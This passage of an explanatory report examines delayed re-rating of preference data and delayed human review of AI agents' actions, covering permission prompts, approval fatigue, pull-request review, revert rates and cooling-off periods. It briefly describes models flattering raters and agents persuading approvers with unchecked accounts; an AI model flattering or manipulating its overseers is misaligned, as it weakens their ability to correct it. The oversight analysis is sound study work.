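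Filtering has a similar weakness. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports that training on the half of a preference dataset that a reward model learned most easily gave better results than training on all of it. But a false claim that nearly everyone believes at first is also easy to learn, so this filter would keep it. Discarding the comparisons that people later reverse can remove the cases where raters noticed a mistake.

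With a small sample, it is best to start with auditing. Zhang and colleagues recommend including repeated items every time a developer updates a system, reporting how consistently people rate them, and checking over several rounds whether an improvement persists. If the developer later trains on the audited comparisons, the next audit needs new comparisons.

### Dropout, staleness and the length of the wait

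Some raters will not come back, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Suppose 700 of 1,000 raters return and 32% of them reverse. If none of the missing 300 would have reversed, the reversal rate for all 1,000 is 22%, and if all of them would have, it is 52%. Dropout biases the excess reversal less than it biases either group's reversal rate, provided the treated raters and the controls drop out for similar reasons. The developer should compare the first ratings of raters who returned with those of raters who didn't, and can give more weight to returning raters who resemble the missing ones.

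Paying people for the second session helps. Gebreegziabher and colleagues offered $40, or up to $100 in total for regular check-ins and full written answers. They still obtained second ratings for fewer than half of the conversations, partly because their software waited for a matching email. In the UK trial of personal advice, everyone was sent a second survey and few dropped out.

Asking people to re-rate the same item too often introduces errors. *Assessment of Prediction Techniques* (2017) describes an experiment in which 110 people rated 220 photographs, five of which were shown repeatedly. Ratings of the repeated photographs were stable from the second time to the fourth but varied significantly more on the fifth, which the researchers attributed to fatigue. Zhang and colleagues repeated only one idea per person because their survey already took 20 to 30 minutes.

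Old ratings can stay accurate for years. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) examined 1,444 cases in which someone had rated the same film twice, typically three years apart. The two sets of ratings put a person's films in the same order 86% of the time. That is higher than the 68% for chatbot answers after three days, probably because two films usually differ more than two answers to one question.

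The outputs become outdated much faster. If a developer waits two months for second ratings and releases a new model every month, the corrections apply to a model that nobody uses any more. The new model may flatter people in a different way. Prediction-powered inference in its basic form assumes that the re-rated items come from the same population as the rest, so the developer can't simply apply the old corrections to the new model's outputs. A finding such as "long answers lose approval" is more likely to carry over than the labels, but it also needs checking on new outputs. Facts change too, so fact-checkers have to consider what was true when the model answered.

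Randomizing the delay helps the developer choose how long to wait. If the excess reversal is 8 points after a week and still 8 after a month, a week is enough. A day may be too short if people still remember their first choice, though hiding the repeats among new comparisons makes them less likely to remember. When the outcome takes months, as with a job application, simulating it may be more practical than waiting.

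### Other ways to spend the money

Suppose a comparison takes three minutes and raters earn $20 an hour, so each judgment costs $1. The table shows what else a developer could buy for the $5,000 that 5,000 re-ratings would cost, using plausible but invented rates of pay.

| Use of $5,000 | What it buys | Errors it reduces most |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of new comparisons | 5,000 | Gaps in coverage |
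| Second opinions from other raters | 5,000 | Careless slips |
| Three extra minutes for the first look | 5,000 longer judgments | Faults that take time to find |
| Experts at $100 an hour | 1,000 judgments | Ignorance of the subject |
| Half-hour fact-checks at $40 an hour | 250 checks | False claims |
| Delayed re-ratings | 5,000, minus the cost of dropout | Approval that fades |

Research on labelling budgets tends to favour new comparisons over repeated ones. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, gave several language models a budget of 12,000 labels. Labelling 12,000 examples once always beat labelling 4,000 examples three times and taking the majority. They also tried labelling 10,000 examples once, then getting two more labels for each of the 1,000 whose labels looked most likely to be wrong. On detecting offensive language, the best version of this approach averaged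 81.6, compared with 81.5 for single labels and 80.4 for majority votes. A method that adjusted for errors without relabelling scored 81.8.

Evaluations show a similar pattern with some exceptions. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that more items were better for counting which model won more often, but more ratings per item were better for measuring the average size of a model's errors.

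Recommender systems provide some evidence in favor of re-rating. *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (2017) reports that Amatriain and colleagues found that asking users to re-rate old items might be better than asking them to rate new ones, and that it improved accuracy by around 5%. But these systems learn each user's taste, and a developer who trains one model for everyone has less reason to ask the same person again.

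More raters don't help when they all make the same mistake. If each rater independently has a 65% chance of approving a particular wrong answer, about the rate in one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, a majority of three raters will approve it 72% of the time, and a majority of nine 83%. Experts or people with more time might find the error, and a fact-check almost certainly would if the claim is checkable.

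Forcing people to spend longer on a first look can also distort their ratings. *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems* (2023) reports that song ratings changed substantially when a service made users wait before they could press certain rating buttons. But people who had already waited nine seconds for the "like" button were more willing to wait another three for the "super-like", so the delays partly changed which button seemed worth waiting for. Any wait a developer imposes on raters should be the same for every answer.

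One fact-check can serve every rater who sees the same pair of answers, so fact-checks may cost less than they appear to in the table. There is no reason to delay showing raters information that already exists, and the developer may train a model on their mistakes in the meantime. An AI tool could make checking much cheaper, but a tool based on the model that wrote the answers may share its errors.

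Re-rating is harder to replace when ratings depend on the user's own preferences and there is no fact to check. A person may enjoy flattery at first and find it tiresome a few weeks later, and neither an expert nor a second rater can report that change for them. A developer could spend most of the budget on new comparisons and fact-checking, and keep a few per cent for asking the same people again about tone, advice and other matters of taste.

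## Delayed review of approvals in use

A rating in a training dataset affects what later models do. Other approvals take effect immediately, as when a developer lets an AI agent run a command, merges its code into a product, or signs off a report it has drafted. Reviewing one of these approvals later is useful only if someone can still stop or undo the approved action. A reviewer who wrongly objects also delays real work.

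### Permission requests

Coding agents edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, and many ask for permission at each step. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks.

Approving 97% of requests would be reasonable if 97% were harmless, and most probably are. To test how people respond to a harmful one, Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and replaced the text of one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

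The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers on real projects may be more careful. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making the automated checker the default in place of permission requests. Testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start, which could explain part of the decline, but repetition probably had some effect too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue".

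Most of the 910 testers who approved the command would presumably have changed their minds if someone had drawn their attention to it. Approvals like these fail because users don't pay enough attention, and asking them again a week later is a slow way to fix that. Giving users fewer requests and more time for each would probably help more. The figures for plans also support this, although a user who rejects a plan may only want a small change to it.

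### How people approve code and documents

Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, and someone approves it by merging it into the shared code. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that developers merged 71.5% of 33,596 pull requests from five agents. The median time to a decision was less than an hour for OpenAI's Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for GitHub Copilot. For changes meant to make software run faster, *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) reports a median time to merge of under two minutes (0.03 hours) when an agent wrote the change and 2.65 hours when a person did.

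Pull requests written with AI often have no recorded human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71% of agents' pull requests had a recorded review, but only AI agents reviewed 58% of those. A person therefore took part in the recorded review of about 30% of all the agents' pull requests. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI had no review or comment from anyone else. The developer who gave the agent its task may still have read the code without leaving a comment.

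Developers also readily accept agents' edits to documentation. According to *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026), they accepted an average of 86.8% of agents' line edits in documentation-related pull requests. In about a third of cases, nobody later deleted any lines from the same files. This is weaker evidence of quality than it would be for code, because a mistake in a manual doesn't cause a crash that would reveal it.

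### How long merged code lasts

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) found that agents' code lasted somewhat longer than human-written code across 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects. If developers often approved bad code from agents, we would expect them to rewrite it sooner than code from people. By the end of 2025, developers and agents had changed or deleted 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human-written ones, with every pull request counting equally. Within the same projects, agents' lines were changed at 0.83 times the rate of human-written lines (the hazard ratio).

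Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 projects and did not detect a difference between the rates at which agents' lines and human-written lines were changed (hazard ratio 1.11, confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). However, agents' lines received corrective work, mainly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human-written ones. Each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests merged without review was associated with about 6% more maintenance of agents' code relative to human code, though projects that skip review more often may also be less careful in other ways.

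The choice of method explains some of the disagreement between studies. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab analysed their data in 88 ways to compare how soon agent and human code changed. For Copilot and other agents that developers supervise closely, the method affected the size of the difference but hardly ever its direction. For Devin, which works more independently, the agent's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects, but in only 3 once the researchers accounted for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together.

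Counting fixes is also difficult. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests for 30 days each. In 22.9% of cases, a later bug fix touched one of the same files. When people and a language model checked whether the fix corrected the earlier change, the figure fell to 4.5%. In the same projects, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes came within the first week.

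Ordinary activity can look like repair work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company where developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after an AI-written change than after other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they may have been busier in general rather than repairing the AI-written changes.

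A revert, which undoes a change completely, is closer to withdrawing an approval.

| Agent | Reverted | Human-written code, same study | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% | 11.5% | Kraishan |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 11.5% | Kraishan |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 11.5% | Kraishan |
| Copilot | 12.5% | 11.5% | Kraishan |
| Devin | 14.5% | 11.5% | Kraishan |
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* |
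| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* |

The first five rows come from Kraishan's *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which covers the 90 days after each merge. Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people. The other rows come from *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), which counts individual commits, the smaller steps that make up a pull request. The rates are comparable only within a study. Kraishan's are much higher partly because he looked for messages that mentioned a revert on the file each pull request had changed most, so he may have included reverts of other changes to that file.

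At Google, reviewers seem to catch many problems in AI-generated code before merging. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* that AI-generated changes drew 1.92 times as many comment threads that the author had to resolve before submitting as human-written ones did. Once merged, the AI-generated changes were reverted about 0.9 times as often.

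### What a revert shows about the first approval

A revert shows that someone no longer wanted the change, but it can follow a sensible approval. The person who reverted the change may not be the one who approved it, and may have learned something the approver couldn't have known, such as that another team had changed its plans. *ReDef* (2025) built a dataset of software defects from reverts, but had to discard about half of the reverted changes, mostly because nobody had stated the reason for the revert clearly enough.

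Bad approvals also don't always lead to a revert, because developers often repair a faulty change instead of removing it, and some faults go unnoticed. Tran and colleagues found that computing costs grew about 5% more over the year for functions written mostly by AI than for those written mostly by people, and memory use grew about 8% more. Developers are unlikely to revert a function for being slightly wasteful, but a reviewer who had known about the extra resource use might have asked for a better version.

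So the revert rate can be low even if there are many approvals that people would not repeat. A company could estimate how many by asking the original reviewers to judge a random sample of merged changes again a few weeks later, with human-written changes as controls.

### Cooling-off periods

Consumer law has long given people time to reconsider a decision. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule gives buyers three business days to cancel many sales made at their home or at a seller's temporary location, such as a hotel room. The European Union gives people who buy online, by phone or on the doorstep 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason. For goods, this period normally starts on delivery. For some loans secured on the borrower's home, US law also generally bars the lender from paying out the money until three business days have passed.

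Kiplinger's *Did You Know There's a Cure for Buyer's Remorse?* describes the three-day cancellation rule as protection against buying on impulse or in the excitement of the moment. Few people seem to use it. When the law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed sellers for *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), they overwhelmingly said that buyers rarely or never cancelled. Studies from the 1960s and 1980s had similar results.

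One explanation is that buyers don't take in the written notice. In Sovern's survey, 53% of sellers who gave only a written notice said nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told buyers about the right to cancel. Buyers may also feel committed to the purchase. *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* (2012) discusses reciprocation, the wish to return a favour, and consistency, the wish to stick to what one has said. Kiplinger describes a sales tactic that exploits both. The salesperson hands over a completed cancellation form and asks the buyer not to sign the contract if they have any doubts, so that cancelling later feels like breaking a promise.

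Low use could also mean that the rule works. Sovern told Marketplace (2024) that businesses may offer better deals because buyers can back out, but that the rule might equally be doing no good. Buyers who have plenty of time before signing need it less. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* reports that people in Victoria, Australia, rarely cancel building and retirement-village contracts because those with doubts drop out before they sign.

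For online shopping, by contrast, *Cooling-Off Hot Deals* argues that some European shoppers use their right of withdrawal so habitually that the extra packaging and transport harm the environment. Online shoppers have no salesperson to disappoint, and their 14 days start when the goods arrive, so they can inspect what they bought before deciding. Someone who signed a contract on the doorstep may know nothing more about the product three days later.

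Research at Deakin University suggests that people are more likely to reconsider a decision when someone asks them to confirm it. Harrison, in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, reports that people with a cooling-off period did not change their minds even when the alternative was better by their own standards. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked if they still wanted to opt in. For AI work, this counts against a waiting period that treats silence as consent. A reviewer who has to confirm an approval at least has an occasion to reconsider it, although a company that required confirmation of every approval would soon recreate approval fatigue.

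### When a second look pays

Suppose people approve 1,000 pieces of AI work, 50 of which are bad. A second review withdraws approval from 40% of the bad pieces (20) and 10% of the good ones (95). Even ignoring the harm from delay, the review is worthwhile only if a bad approval does more than 4.75 times (95/20) as much harm as a wrong withdrawal.

In general, let q be the share of approvals that are bad, s the share of those that the second look stops, and f the share of good approvals that it wrongly withdraws. If a bad approval costs L, a wrong withdrawal costs W, and looking and waiting cost c per approval, the second look pays when

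q × s × L > (1 − q) × f × W + c

In the example, L must be more than 4.75W + 50c. If a wrong withdrawal costs $100 and each second look costs $5, including the delay, a bad approval must cost more than $725.

The break-even point depends heavily on how common bad approvals are and on what the second reviewer knows.

| Second look at 1,000 approvals | Bad approvals | Stopped | Good ones withdrawn | Break-even ratio, ignoring c |
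|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 50 | 20 | 95 | 4.75 |
| Bad approvals are rarer | 10 | 4 | 99 | 24.75 |
| The reviewer only thinks again | 50 | 7.5 | 95 | 12.7 |
| The reviewer sees new evidence | 50 | 40 | 19 | 0.5 |

The rates in the third row, 15% and 10%, come from the tricky base-rate problems in the two-response experiments. The rates in the last row, 80% and 2%, are invented, but a failed test or a fact-check could plausibly match them. A company that can make only one improvement should probably give second reviewers new information.

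It can also reduce the harm from wrong withdrawals. In the first example, the second look flags 115 pieces of work, and only 20 of them (17%) are bad. Cancelling all 115 would waste the 95 that are not bad. Sending them all to an expert would only take up the expert's time and add some delay.

### Choosing what should wait

Some approvals are much riskier than others, so reviewing all of them a second time is rarely the best plan. Meta uses a model to sort code changes by how likely they are to cause trouble. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of flagging the riskiest 10% of changes to catch 60% of those that cause production incidents.

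If a company could sort the 1,000 approvals that well, the 100 it flagged would include 30 of the 50 bad ones. A second look at those 100 would stop 12 bad approvals and withdraw 7 good ones, which would be worthwhile even if a bad approval were only 0.6 times as harmful as a wrong withdrawal. A second look at the other 900 would stop 8 bad approvals and withdraw 88 good ones, which would be worthwhile only if a bad approval were at least 11 times as harmful.

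For the approvals that deserve a second look, the company then has to decide whether it should come before or after they take effect. Waiting prevents the whole cost of each bad approval that the reviewer catches. A later review saves only the part that someone can still undo. Call that part r, and let d be the cost of delaying one approval. With 20 bad approvals caught in every 1,000, waiting is better when

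20 × (1 − r) × L > 1,000 × d, or (1 − r) × L > 50d

Suppose an agent is about to delete old customer records that nobody could recover, and a mistake would cost $10,000. Then r is 0, and waiting is better if the delay costs less than $200 per approval. For a change to a web page where a mistake would cost $1,000 and restoring the old version would save 95% of that, waiting is better only if the delay costs less than $1.

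| What to do | Which approvals | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a second look | Hard to undo and costly if wrong, or based on a persuasive case the approver couldn't check | Deleting data, signing a contract, accepting an AI's advice to change a patient's treatment |
| Take effect now, review later | Easy to undo, with faults that take time to appear | Most new code, internal documentation, a draft budget |
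| No second look | Cheap, routine and easy to undo, or fully covered by automatic tests | Reformatting a file, running existing tests |

A persuasive source belongs in the first row because it makes the approver's own judgment less reliable. If an agent argues well for a supplier and the manager has only the agent's account to go on, bad approvals will be more common (a higher q), and the manager may well find the account convincing again on review. Persuasion tends to fade over weeks, so waiting a day is unlikely to remove much of it. The wait has to be long enough for somebody to check the account by calling the supplier's other customers.

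Meta's RADAR system already sorts work in roughly this way. Risky changes wait for a human reviewer. Some human-written changes that look safe can take effect at once, with a human review afterwards, and those that pass stricter checks need no human review. Changes from automated tools take effect after a set delay, during which a person can still reject them. A tool that uses AI to make one kind of change qualifies for this route only if its changes have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people have rarely rejected or reverted them.

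RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes. These were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. RADAR is meant to pick out safe changes, so most of this difference is expected. It suggests that the sorting works, but doesn't show that skipping human review made anything safer. The delay for automated tools resembles a cooling-off period, and it too may pass unnoticed unless someone is assigned to look.

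When work takes effect before it is reviewed, the company can schedule the review by when faults tend to appear. Half of the confirmed fixes within 30 days came in the first week, so a review after about a week could use what had gone wrong by then. Waiting much longer makes the change harder to reverse, because other people will have built on it. Even the work in the last row needs occasional checks of a small random sample, or the company won't notice if bad approvals become more common.

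### Agents that finish in minutes

An agent can write, test and submit a change before its supervisor has read the notification. If every step had to wait a day, a one-hour task could take months, and few companies would accept that.

Very few steps need to wait. Suppose an agent takes 300 steps to update a billing system, and only three are hard to undo: deleting the old records, charging customers and emailing them. The agent can finish the other 297 on a copy of the system and queue those three for the supervisor to review the next morning, together with test results that didn't exist when the agent asked to begin. The supervisor then makes only three decisions rather than 300, although the task takes a day instead of an hour.

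Supervisors can also give some of their attention earlier, to the plan. Claude Code's users turned down plans 13 times as often as individual requests, and a faulty plan is easy to change before the agent has done any work. A supervisor can approve the plan carefully, let the agent carry out the reversible steps and then check the few irreversible ones, which means reviewing the work twice without interrupting it. Anthropic now lets an automated checker handle most requests but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Those reviewers need a specific question to answer, since a forced pause alone may do little.

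The objection is stronger when later work depends on a step still awaiting review. If an agent builds ten more features on a database design and a reviewer rejects the design the next day, the agent may have to discard all ten. Reviewers should therefore see such steps first, even if they are technically easy to undo.

In an emergency, waiting may do more damage than a mistake would. If a website outage is costing a company $1,000 a minute and an agent proposes restoring yesterday's version, the supervisor shouldn't wait overnight to decide. The supervisor can approve the proposal at once, keep a copy of the broken version, and review the permanent repair after the site is running again.
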